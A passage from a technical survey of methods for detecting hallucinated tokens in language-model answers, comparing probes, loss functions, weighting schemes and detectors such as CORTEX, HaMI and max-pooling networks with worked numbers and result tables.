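If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. With r = 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Training keeps W fixed and adjusts A, B and the probe together, so the hidden states change in ways that make errors easier to detect. Obeso and colleagues put adapters in every layer below the probe. Training them for Llama-3.1-8B on the full set of about 25,000 labelled answers took less than two hours on one H100 GPU.

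The third option is to train a second language model to assess the text, like the detectors of Min and colleagues. It needs only the text, so it also works for commercial models that don't expose their hidden states. However, it has no access to the original model's internal signs of uncertainty.

A project could also ask the model that wrote an answer to check it. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from a model's answer back to it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia questions but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the model with adapters to give the correct "yes" or "no" answer hardly helped. They acknowledge that a better set-up, such as letting the model reason first, might do more.

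### Two losses for a span that is too long

Training uses cross-entropy to compare each token's score with its label. For a token with error score p, the loss is −ln p if the token is labeled wrong and −ln(1 − p) if it is labeled correct. The token-wise loss sums this over all tokens. It treats every token in a wrong span as equally wrong, even if only one of them is false.

The span-max loss looks only at the highest score in the span. Suppose a probe gives the three tokens of a wrong span the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The two losses are:

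- token-wise: −ln 0.1 − ln 0.2 − ln 0.9 = 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 4.02
- span-max: −ln 0.9 = 0.105

The token-wise loss is nearly forty times as large, and almost all of it comes from two tokens that may be correct. If the same span is correct, the two losses are much closer, at 2.63 and 2.30. Every token in a correct span should have a low score, so the single score of 0.9 is penalized heavily under both.

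Obeso and colleagues combine the two losses and change the mixture as training goes on:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ w_i × CE(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ CE(y_s, highest p_i in s)

CE is the cross-entropy, y_i and y_s are the labels of token i and span s, and w_i is the weight of token i. The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over the labelled spans. The mixing weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

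Starting with the span-max loss alone would be risky. An untrained probe might arbitrarily score three tokens 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51. The span-max loss would then raise only the third score, making that token more likely to score highest next time too. The token-wise loss trains all three, and over many spans the tokens that carry real evidence of error come to score higher than the others. The span-max loss can then concentrate on those tokens.

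With this change, a single high score can satisfy the loss, so the probe may flag only "96" and leave the rest of a false phrase unmarked. That is fine for a warning about a date, but an estimator that has to highlight whole false passages would do better with more weight on the token-wise loss. The penalty for flagging ordinary words outside the labelled entities also shrinks as ω approaches 1, because those words appear only in the first sum.

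Taking the highest score also makes long entities more likely to be falsely flagged. If each correct token had an independent 5% chance of a high score, a two-token date would be falsely flagged about 10% of the time and a twenty-token citation about 64% of the time. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection* instead uses a weighted average that favours the highest-scoring tokens but still trains on the others.

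### Giving rare errors enough weight

When one token in twenty-five is wrong, an estimator can reach a low average loss by giving every token a low score. Training therefore has to weight some tokens more than others.

Obeso and colleagues use w_i to weight tokens inside labelled entities ten times as heavily as other tokens. If a fifth of the tokens are inside entities, this raises their share of the total weight from 20% to 71%. Wrong and correct entities get the same weight, so the weighting doesn't change the balance between them.

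Other methods weight the wrong tokens themselves. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, a detector for answers based on retrieved documents, multiply the loss on wrong tokens by the ratio of correct tokens to wrong ones. With 5% of tokens wrong, that ratio is 19. Min and colleagues use a similar scheme with soft labels. If a_i is the soft label of token i and s_i its score, the loss on that token is

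−[u × a_i × ln s_i + v × (1 − a_i) × ln(1 − s_i)]

Here v is the share of tokens whose label exceeds a threshold, and u is the share of the rest. In the bridge paragraph with its one wrong date, v is 0.04 and u is 0.96. The two wrong tokens have a total weight of 2 × 0.96 = 1.92, and the 48 correct ones have the same total weight, 48 × 0.04 = 1.92.

Min and colleagues' formula computes these shares separately for each solution. If a solution has no errors, v is 0, so all its tokens get a weight of 0 and the detector learns nothing from it. A solution with half its tokens wrong also counts about 6.5 times as much as one with 4% wrong. Computing u and v once over the whole training set would avoid both problems.

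Even so, the weighted loss gave a higher F1 than the plain one on all four of Min and colleagues' mathematics test sets, when they set the detectors' thresholds so that about 96% of tokens in error-free solutions stayed unflagged. Giving wrong tokens more weight also makes the scores higher than the true chance of error, so they need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection* uses focal loss, which reduces the weight of tokens that the estimator already scores well. The common form multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the square of the gap between score and label. A correct token with an error score of 0.05 keeps 0.25% of its loss, while a wrong token with a score of 0.1 keeps 81%. Removing focal loss from the paper's combined objective lowered AUC by 0.37. But the objective then lacked its main loss on individual tokens, so the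 drop doesn't show that focal loss is better than ordinary cross-entropy.

### Probes against uncertainty scores

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty: token entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy. For semantic entropy, they cut the answer off just before each entity and had the model write ten continuations, each up to twice the entity's length. GPT-4.1 grouped the continuations by meaning, and the entropy over the groups became the entity's score. The other methods gave each entity the score of its highest-scoring token.

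The table shows their results for Llama-3.3-70B on the long answers of LongFact and on TriviaQA, where each answer is a single fact.

| Method | AUC on LongFact | Wrong entities caught on LongFact at a 10% false-alarm rate | AUC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
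| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Semantic entropy needs ten extra continuations per entity, yet it has no better AUC on long answers than token entropy, which takes almost no extra compute. One likely reason is that a long answer can continue truthfully in many ways. After "The Forth Bridge opened in", the model might write a year, a month or the name of a ceremony. This variety would raise semantic entropy even if every continuation were true, while a false date that the model always repeated would keep it low.

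Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are wrong. At a 10% false-alarm rate, each method wrongly flags 80 of the 800 correct entities. Token entropy catches about 61 errors, so 43% of its flags are right. The LoRA probe catches about 145, so 64% of its flags are right, but it misses 55 errors. Mistakes in Claude's labels affect all these figures.

Uncertainty measures are more competitive on short answers. On TriviaQA with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe and 0.97 for the LoRA probe. The TriviaQA test set is easier than everyday questions because it includes only questions for which five sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

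Useful probes don't need very large training sets. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for three other models, of 7 to 24 billion parameters, using only 2,000 labelled answers per model. On LongFact, the linear probes had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85, and the LoRA probes had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89.

All the LongFact results cover only entities that Claude had already marked. They therefore exclude the probes' false alarms on the ordinary words between entities, where the training penalty fades. In actual use, the text also comes without marked entities.

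Prasad and colleagues tested a system that finds entities itself. Its two probes both use attention to combine the hidden states of several tokens. One predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and the other gives each resulting entity a single score. On entities marked by Gemini, the scoring probe had an AUC of 0.94. When both probes ran during generation, with a fixed threshold, 85% to 88% of their flags were right, but they caught only 56% to 61% of the errors. These figures don't isolate the effect of having to find entities, because AUC and recall are different measures and the generated answers came from a further-trained version of the model. They do show that a detector with an AUC of 0.94 can still miss many errors.

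Detectors for mixture-of-experts models can also use routing signals. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Fonseca and colleagues trained classifiers on signals such as how uncertain the router's choice was and how much the chosen experts' outputs disagreed. Their best classifiers had an average token-level AUC of 0.76 for OLMoE, a small open model, and 0.75 for Gemma-4-26B, compared with 0.64 and 0.54 for token entropy. However, the answers were at most 65 tokens long. They also did not compare their classifiers with a linear probe on the same models' hidden states, so it is unclear whether the routing signals add anything to such a probe.

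### What adapters do to the model's own writing

Unlike a linear probe, adapters change the language model's hidden states, and if they stay on while the model generates text, they change its answers too. To measure this effect on Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues compared the adapted model's next-token probabilities with the original's, had GPT-4.1 choose between the two models' answers, and ran the adapted model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

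The comparison of probabilities uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token v the probability q(v) and the adapted model gives it q′(v), the divergence at one position is

KL = Σ q′(v) × ln(q′(v) / q(v))

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. With only two possible tokens, lowering the first one's probability from 0.90 to 0.74 gives a divergence of about 0.10, while lowering it to 0.87 gives 0.0046.

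To limit the change, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is either the KL divergence or the ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the adapted model to predict the next token of the training text.

| Estimator | AUC on LongFact | KL divergence | Wins against the original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0 | 50% | 70.9% |
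| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 36% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.050 | 34% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.888 | 0.061 | 47% | 72.1% |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.051 | 33% | 67.6% |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.0046 | 53% | 71.2% |

Without a penalty, the adapted model wins only about a third of the comparisons and loses more than seven points on MMLU. A KL penalty with λ = 0.5 removes nearly all of this damage and keeps about 90% of the AUC gain over the linear probe. The language-modelling penalty is less dependable. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.5 slightly increases the divergence, probably because the model overfits the training text.

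The 53% win rate is probably noise. With λ at 0.9999, almost all of the training loss penalizes changes to the model, yet the adapted model's win rate was only 46%. Both win rates fall outside the margin of error that Obeso and colleagues give for an even match, so the margin is likely too narrow.

Most of their experiments used the language-modelling penalty with λ = 0.01, which gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 34%. The AUCs are still valid because the probes scored answers that the original model had written. But the KL penalty is a better choice for a LoRA probe that runs during generation, though the AUC will probably be slightly lower. Alternatively, the original model can write the answer while an adapted copy reads it, but this requires processing every token twice.

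The changes in the model's writing are not all harmful. Obeso and colleagues noticed that some models became more cautious when trained with a weak penalty and the probe on the last layer. Asked for the referee of a 2022 rugby match, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name. The adapted version gave another wrong name but added that it could not confirm the answer. They offer this as an anecdote and did not measure how often it happens.

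### Small readers against the models that labelled their data

Min and colleagues built their TokenHD detectors by training four sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, for one pass over their soft-labelled mathematical solutions. The table compares each detector with the same model before training, prompted to quote the errors. Scores are token-level F1 on solutions with errors, except in the last column.

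| Size (parameters) | Math-500, before training | Math-500, after training | AIME-2025, after training | Tokens left unflagged in error-free Math-500 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10% | 64% | 64% | 94.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 24% | 64% | 67% | 98.1% |
| 4 billion | 42% | 65% | 67% | 98.1% |
| 8 billion | 49% | 65% | 69% | 98.7% |

Before training, the largest model is about five times as good as the smallest. After training, the models score almost the same on Math-500, and the larger ones score a few points higher on AIME-2025, a set of harder competition problems. The main benefit of a larger model is fewer false alarms. In error-free Math-500 solutions, the smallest detector flags 5.2% of tokens and the largest flags 1.3%.

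The detectors also beat three of the four critics that labelled their training data. On Math-500, R1-Qwen3-8B scored 44%, GPT-4.1 47% and QwQ-32B 55%. The fourth critic, o4-mini, scored 71% there and beat the detectors on all four mathematics sets.

The detector's F1 is 65%, compared with about 78% for the critics' combined labels it was trained on, so it has learned most of what those labels contain but hasn't surpassed them. It is cheaper to run than o4-mini because it scores all the tokens in one pass, whereas o4-mini first writes out its reasoning and then needs another step to match its quotations to the text.

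The largest detector has a higher AUC than even o4-mini, at 0.87 to 0.90 on the four sets against 0.79 to 0.85. But Min and colleagues scored the critics' tokens as either 0 or 1, which limits how finely a critic can rank them. Averaging several readings by o4-mini, as they did for the training labels, would have made the comparison fairer.

More data and larger models bring diminishing returns. F1 rose more slowly once training used about half the solutions, and a 14-billion-parameter detector scored only about two points higher on Math-500 than the 8-billion-parameter one. Improving the labels looks more promising than collecting more of the same kind.

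### Comparing hidden states with and without the documents

When an answer draws on retrieved documents, the detector can use the documents as evidence. CORTEX does so by having an open model read the same answer twice:

1. Give the model the question, the documents and the answer, and record the final-layer hidden state of each answer token.
2. Repeat this without the documents.
3. Subtract the second hidden state from the first to get the change d_i that the documents cause at token i.
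4. Subtract from d_i the changes at earlier answer tokens, weighted by how much attention token i pays to each. The result is the residual c_i.
5. Feed d_i and c_i into a small neural network, which gives the token an error score.
6. Smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens.

Furumai and colleagues expect the documents to change the hidden states of supported tokens more coherently than those of invented ones. The network receives the whole difference vector, not just its magnitude, so it can also learn which changes indicate a contradiction.

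The residual is meant for text that the documents support only indirectly. Suppose an answer takes the years 1882 and 1890 from a document and then says construction took eight years. The years are already in the answer, so adding the document may change little at "eight", and the word could look invented. Subtracting the earlier changes lets the network take into account support that reached the word through the rest of the answer.

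The smoothing step assumes that neighbouring tokens usually have the same label. It gives every possible sequence of correct and wrong labels a weight, which is a product of factors. A token with score s contributes s if the sequence labels it wrong and 1 − s if the sequence labels it correct. Each pair of neighbours contributes 0.993 if their labels match and 0.007 if they differ. A token's smoothed score is the share of the total weight that belongs to sequences that label it wrong.

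If three consecutive tokens score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, smoothing raises the middle score to 0.95. If they score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the middle score falls to 0.11. This suits RAGTruth, where marked spans average more than nine words, but it can lower the scores of short errors too much. For example, if both tokens of a wrong date score 0.99 in a long answer whose other tokens all score 0.01, smoothing lowers the date's scores to about 0.33. A detector for names and dates should use much weaker smoothing, or none.

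Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on RAGTruth's question-answering tasks and on HalluRAG. In HalluRAG, GPT-4o judged whole sentences, and every token in a false sentence counts as wrong. The table shows what each component added on RAGTruth with Qwen3-8B as the reader. SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states from a single reading with the documents, is a baseline.

| Method | Average precision | AUC |
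|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 41.8% | 0.882 |
| SAPLMA with smoothing | 50.9% | 0.917 |
| CORTEX, change only | 47.3% | 0.907 |
| CORTEX, change and residual | 53.4% | 0.916 |
| CORTEX, change, residual and smoothing | 59.4% | 0.937 |

A random scorer would have an average precision of about 5% here, so all five are far better than chance. Each component of CORTEX helps, but smoothing helps SAPLMA even more.

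The same is true of the strongest competitor, RAGLens, which picks out individual features from the model's internal vectors. In the main comparison, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, CORTEX leads RAGLens by 14 points of average precision on RAGTruth. When both use smoothing, the lead shrinks to 5 points, and RAGLens has a marginally higher AUC (0.930 against 0.928). On HalluRAG, smoothed RAGLens has the higher average precision with two of the three readers. Comparing the two readings seems to help on RAGTruth's human labels, but much of CORTEX's reported lead comes from smoothing, which any detector could add.

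CORTEX measures whether the documents support an answer, not whether the answer is true. In one example, it gave high error scores to sensible advice that was missing from the documents. A company whose support assistant must keep to approved documents would want that warning, but users of a general assistant might find it a nuisance. To score a whole answer, Furumai and colleagues use its highest token score, which performed about as well as the best detectors trained on response-level labels.

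### What each design needs at run time

| Design | Must have access to | Extra computation | Works during generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The writing model's hidden states | Almost none | Yes |
| LoRA probe | The writing model's weights | Little, or a second pass if an adapted copy reads the text | Yes, but the adapters can change the answer |
| Pair of attention probes | The writing model's hidden states | Little | Yes, once an entity is complete |
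| Routing signals | The router and experts of a mixture-of-experts model | About three times the time of plain generation | Yes |
| TokenHD | The question and answer | One pass through a model of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Designed for finished answers |
| CORTEX | The question, documents and answer, and any open model | Two passes through a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters | No, because smoothing uses later tokens |

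The last two designs could still be used during generation. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so a detector like TokenHD could score each sentence as it appears. CORTEX could do the same if it smoothed over earlier tokens only. Neither group tested this, and both detectors would probably lose some accuracy, CORTEX because it would smooth over fewer tokens and TokenHD because it was trained on complete solutions.

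On the 5,934 RAGTruth answers, extracting the hidden states, training CORTEX's network and evaluating it took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

For an open model that answers from memory, a linear probe is the sensible place to start. It can't harm the model's answers, and on long answers it provides most of the improvement over token entropy. Adapters are worth adding if another three or four points of AUC justify the KL penalty and the checks on the model's writing. A closed model needs a separate reader. If the answers come with source documents, CORTEX is a reasonable choice, but it should be compared against a smoothed single-reading probe as a baseline, since that probe needs only one pass.

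## Training on response-level labels, and how the results compare

If a 700-token answer is labeled "correct", every token in it is correct, but if it is labeled "incorrect", we know only that at least one token is wrong. Multiple-instance learning is designed for this kind of label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which applies it to reasoning steps, gives the standard assumption that a bag of instances is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative otherwise. For response-level labels, the bag is the response, the instances are its tokens, and "positive" means wrong. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) uses the same approach to find security flaws in code, and lists earlier uses in cancer diagnosis and animal detection.

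An estimator can learn which tokens matter by comparing many responses. Suppose training raises the highest token score in every incorrect answer and lowers the highest token score in every correct one. A high score on the word "bridge" soon disappears because the word is just as common in correct answers, while a high score on a hidden-state pattern that accompanies guessed dates remains because that pattern is rare in correct answers.

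The same process also preserves patterns that tend to occur in incorrect answers without being errors themselves. If a model makes most of its mistakes about obscure engineers, the estimator may learn to give the engineer's name a high score even when only the date is wrong. It would then classify the answer correctly but highlight the wrong words.

The span-max loss of Obeso and colleagues applies the same idea on a smaller scale. It uses a labelled span as the bag, so the search covers a few tokens rather than several hundred.

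### Reading the last token, or averaging them all

The simplest method trains an ordinary probe on the hidden state of the last token, using the response's label, so it doesn't need to locate the error. In a model that processes text from left to right, each hidden state depends on the text before it, so the last one can contain a summary of the whole answer. SAPLMA in its original form works this way. The method depends on evidence of an early mistake still being present in the last hidden state, and there is no particular reason to expect that when the answer runs to several paragraphs.

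Averaging the hidden states uses every position. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, using Llama-2-7B's answers to reading-comprehension questions. Another language model gave each answer a single label. Their simplest probe averages the hidden states over all layers and tokens, then passes the result to a small neural network. Probes built from transformer layers, which can weight positions differently, performed better. They also have more capacity, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap was due to averaging.

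### HaMI's highest-scoring tokens

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, introduced HaMI, which chooses the tokens during training. It works as follows:

1. A two-layer neural network gives each token's hidden state an error score.
2. HaMI keeps the k highest scores, where k is a tenth of the number of tokens, rounded down, plus one.
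3. The average of those k scores is the score of the whole response.
4. Training compares incorrect responses with correct ones and adjusts the network to separate their scores.

If S_wrong and S_correct are the scores of an incorrect and a correct response, the loss is

1 − S_wrong + S_correct

With scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.5. In a correct response, training lowers the highest scores, which belong to the tokens that look most like errors. A second term, (s_i − s_{i−1})², penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens. It reflects the expectation that words near an error also carry evidence of it.

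The full version of HaMI also samples several answers to the question. It multiplies every hidden state by 1 + P, where P is the share of samples that mean the same as the answer. Niu, Haddadi and Pang measured the benefit of choosing tokens by comparing the full version with variants that use a fixed position. The table shows the AUC for judging whole answers, with the average answer length in brackets.

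| Tokens used | Llama, TriviaQA (10) | Mistral, TriviaQA (13.5) | Mistral, SQuAD (15) | Llama, SQuAD (17.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| Second to last | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.807 | 0.778 |
| Last | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.825 | 0.804 |
| Highest-scoring | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.837 | 0.826 |

Selecting tokens beats using only the last one by 0.007 to 0.030, with an average gain of 0.018. Multiplying by 1 + P adds more, about 0.033 on average. According to the paper, token selection becomes more useful as answers get longer, but the gains don't rise steadily with length. The four average answer lengths are also all under 20 tokens, and answers of several paragraphs weren't tested.

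The benefit also varies between studies. Without the extra samples, HaMI beat SAPLMA in all twelve combinations of model and dataset in the original paper. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) reran both methods on the same four datasets. HaMI won only seven of the twelve comparisons and lost all four with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the last token is a strong baseline on short answers.

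### Why averaging loses a single error

A two-token wrong date makes up about 0.3% of a 700-token answer. If a feature has the value 5 at one of those two tokens and 0 everywhere else, its average over the answer is 5/700, or about 0.007, while its maximum is 5.

A classifier could multiply the average by a large weight to make up for the small shift, but this would also magnify the variation among correct tokens. Suppose the scores of correct tokens are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an error raises one token's score by 5. In a 700-token answer, the error shifts the average by 0.007, which is only about a fifth of the average's standard deviation of 1/√700, or 0.038. The table gives the resulting AUC for telling answers with errors from answers without any under this model.

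| Effect of the errors | AUC using the average | AUC using the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One token in 10 raised by 5 | 0.87 | over 0.99 |
| One token in 700 raised by 5 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| One token in 700 raised by 3 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 70 tokens in 700 raised by 1 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Taking the maximum token score detects a single strong signal far better than averaging does. However, the highest score among correct tokens rises with their number, from about 1.5 for ten tokens to 3.1 for 700, so a moderate signal of 3 no longer stands out in a long answer. Averaging works better when weak evidence is spread over many tokens.

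Fujikawa and Sato prove that if each feature is active on at most s of an answer's T tokens, and the hidden states all have the same norm, the squared gradient of the score is at least (T/s)² times as large with the maximum as with the average. With s = 2 and T = 700, that factor is 122,500. The theorem compares the two rules at identical parameters, one answer at a time. It doesn't imply that a detector learns 122,500 times faster with the maximum, especially as they use the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients.

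HaMI only partly avoids the dilution, because k grows with the length of the answer. For a 700-token answer, k is 71. If both tokens of the wrong date score 1 and the other 69 selected tokens score 0.1, the response's score is 0.125, barely above the 0.1 it would have without the error. Training also pushes up the scores of all 71 selected tokens, even though only two are wrong. A small, fixed k would work better for rare errors in long answers.

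### The max-pooling detector

The detector of Fujikawa and Sato takes maxima of features rather than of finished scores. With hidden states h_1 to h_T, it computes

u_i = ReLU(Wᵀh_i)

v_j = the highest value of feature j among u_1, …, u_T

score = σ(w · v)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W turns each hidden state into 256 features, v contains the highest value of each feature across tokens, and w weights those values. HaMI scores each token separately, so a token has to look suspicious by itself. Here, the final score can combine one feature's maximum from a date in the first paragraph with another's from a duration in the third.

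On four sets of short questions, whose answers average 6 to 35 tokens, the maximum beat the average in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The gain in AUC, averaged over the sets, was about 0.015 to 0.021. The comparison is well controlled because the two versions share the same labels, architecture, number of features and tuning budget. The advantage depends on computing the learned features before taking the maximum. When the detector took maxima of the raw hidden states and computed features afterwards, the maximum did worse than the average in nine of the twelve combinations.

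The detector also added little to response time, a median of 0.5%, because it only updates 256 running maxima as the model writes. The full version of HaMI took 7 to 34 times as long on short questions because it generates four more answers and has another language model compare their meanings.

For long text, Fujikawa and Sato used the LongFact++ answers and labels from Obeso and colleagues. The answers have a median length of about 740 tokens. Each method was trained on 1,000 of them, half correct and half incorrect, and the table shows AUC on 1,500 others.

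| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (last token) | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI without extra samples | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Average of features | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of features | 0.783 | 0.739 |

Reading the last token works much less well on long answers, where SAPLMA trails the maximum by 0.10 to 0.14, compared with an average of 0.01 to 0.05 on the short questions. Answer length alone had an AUC of at most 0.59, so it does not fully explain the pooled detectors' results.

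The maximum and the average, however, perform similarly, and with the larger model they tie. The labels explain why averaging does about as well as the maximum, even though it can obscure errors in long answers. Fujikawa and Sato counted an answer as incorrect only if at least 10% of its checked entities were "not supported". The median answer has 13 or 14 of these entities, so it needs at least two errors to count as incorrect. The 10% threshold allows for some false flags by the labeller, which would otherwise cause almost every long answer to be labelled incorrect. But it also makes the task one of detecting a high error rate, which suits averaging, and it breaks the assumption that a correct bag contains no wrong instances. These detectors have not been tested on finding a single error in 700 tokens.

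### Judging whole answers with token-trained detectors

A fair comparison of the two kinds of label would require training the same detector on the same text, once with each kind, and scoring both versions on the same task. Furumai and colleagues published the closest comparison for answers based on documents. They trained CORTEX only on token labels and scored each answer by its highest token score. SAPLMA and RAGLens were trained directly on response labels. All three detectors received the same answers and documents, processed by the same open models. The table gives the AUC for judging whole answers.

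| Dataset and reader | SAPLMA (response labels) | RAGLens (response labels) | CORTEX (token labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.886 | 0.901 | 0.896 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | 0.860 | 0.881 | 0.908 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.891 | 0.848 |
| HalluRAG, Qwen3-8B | 0.870 | 0.838 | 0.863 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.872 |

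CORTEX has the highest AUC in two of the six settings. It has the highest average precision in four, but by less than 0.001 in two of those. Overall, it performs about as well as the better of the two methods it is compared with. Training on token labels therefore loses little or no performance in judging whole answers, and it also makes it possible to locate errors within them.

The results don't show a clear advantage either, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the features. CORTEX reads each answer with and without the documents, while the other two read it only once. CORTEX also smooths its token scores, though on RAGTruth with Qwen3-8B it led RAGLens even without smoothing, by 0.901 to 0.881. Furumai and colleagues trained a token-level version of SAPLMA for their other tests. Comparing its highest token score for each answer with the response-trained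 SAPLMA's score would come much closer to isolating the effect of the labels.

Token-level labels may help more when they mark errors precisely. The two comparisons in which CORTEX has the higher AUC are both on RAGTruth, where people marked the exact passages that contain errors. HalluRAG's "token" labels mark whole sentences, so they contain less of the detail that is supposed to help. But the datasets also differ in their questions, labellers and retrieved documents, which could also explain the results.

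Judging whole answers also requires weaker smoothing. Furumai and colleagues lowered the factor for matching neighbours from 0.993 to 0.93. The two-token date in the earlier example then keeps a score near 0.97 instead of falling to 0.33, so a short error can still determine the verdict.

Telling whether an answer contains a mistake can be easier than locating the mistake. The detectors that Fonseca and colleagues trained on token labels reached an average AUC of up to 0.91 for whole answers, with each answer again scored by its highest token score, but no more than 0.76 for individual tokens. One reason may be that many of the signals the detectors use accumulate over all the text written so far, so they can indicate that an answer has gone wrong without showing where.

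Probes trained on token-level labels can also be used to score responses unlike those they were trained on. Obeso and colleagues scored each mathematical solution by its highest token score. With Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.845, about the same as semantic entropy at 0.852, and the LoRA probe reached 0.885.

### Why 0.78 and 0.90 are not comparable

The max-pooling detector's 0.74 to 0.78 on LongFact++ is not directly comparable with the 0.90 or more that token-trained probes reach on similar answers, because the detector is scored on how well it ranks whole answers and the probes on how well they rank single entities.

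A probe that classifies entities well may still classify whole answers poorly. On LongFact, the LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B flags 72% of wrong entities at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose an answer has 14 entities and the probe's mistakes are independent. If every entity is correct, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77%. If two are wrong, it is 98%. Marking an answer wrong whenever it has a flag would therefore reject most correct answers. Counting flags or using a stricter threshold would work better, but we can't tell how much better from the entity AUC.

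The two studies also define errors differently. Obeso and colleagues count entities with insufficient information as wrong, while Fujikawa and Sato count only those marked "not supported". Their training sets contain about 25,000 and 1,000 answers, respectively.

Both groups use the same collection of answers, so a direct comparison is possible. A researcher could train an entity probe on the same 1,000 answers as the max-pooling detector, rank the test answers by the share of entities the probe flags, and compute the AUC against the same response labels. Existing probes would be unsuitable because the test set includes roughly 580 answers from the LongFact++ training split.

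### Short answers as a cheap source of labels

Answers that contain one fact are the easiest to label, because a label for the whole response nearly identifies the error. Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes trained on such answers also work on long ones, using Llama-3.1-8B and repeating each training run three times. On long text, probes trained on TriviaQA answers remained about 0.10 AUC behind probes trained on long answers. Adding more short answers helped but didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 AUC behind when tested on TriviaQA.

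This result reflects the training text more than the type of label, since both training sets had entity labels. Each short answer had one labelled entity and each long answer had many. The sets contained equal numbers of answers, so the short set had far fewer labelled entities, which could account for part of the gap. The experiment is a good reason to include long answers in the training data, but it doesn't show that an estimator trained on response-level labels for those same long answers would be 0.10 behind.

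### A controlled comparison from brain scans

A brief search found no experiment on language models that changes only the type of label at equal labelling cost, though it may have missed one. A medical imaging study comes closer. In *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required*, Teneggi, Yi and Sulam (2022) trained two detectors to find bleeding in brain scans, each scan a stack of about 35 images, or slices. One learned from a label for every slice and the other from a single label for each whole scan.

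Both detectors used the same image encoder and final classifier, and trained on the same scans. The scan-trained detector also had an attention component, which combines the slices into one vector by weighting each one. The slice-trained detector scored a scan by its highest slice score, much as CORTEX scores an answer.

With all the training data, the detector trained on slice labels had an AUC of 0.961 for whole scans, and the one trained on scan labels had an AUC of 0.960. The slice-trained detector needed about 602,000 labels and the scan-trained detector about 17,400, a ratio of 35 to 1. On two datasets from other sources, the scan-trained detector scored higher than the slice-trained one. The
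 difference on the first (0.921 against 0.901) could be due to chance, but the difference on the second (0.954 against 0.924) was statistically significant. The scan-trained detector also found the slices that showed bleeding about as well, whether they were identified from its attention weights or from a calculation of how much each slice contributed to the prediction.

Teneggi and colleagues then compared models trained on equal numbers of scan labels and slice labels. The models performed similarly at classifying whole scans from the original data source. For finding the slices with bleeding, slice labels were clearly better up to about 10,000 labels, and scan labels were better beyond that. The crossover is uncertain because each training set above 10,000 labels had only one training run. Equal numbers of labels also don't take equal effort to collect. A scan takes longer to judge than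 a slice, but hospitals can often extract the scan's label from an existing report.

The study shows that with enough labelled scans, a detector can do without slice labels, even for locating the bleeding. However, its numbers don't carry over to long text. A positive scan label leaves only about 35 slices to consider, and on average about 12 of them show bleeding. In a 700-token answer with one wrong date, only two tokens are wrong. Both brain-scan detectors also did worse when the bleeding covered only a few consecutive slices.

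For scan-level labels to work as well as slice-level labels, the detector also had to learn to recognise bleeding itself. Teneggi and colleagues note that bleeding can appear alongside other findings, such as signs of earlier surgery, and that a label for the whole scan may not be enough to tell them apart. Similarly, a detector trained to find errors in text could mistake an obscure subject for an error.

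### When each kind of label suffices

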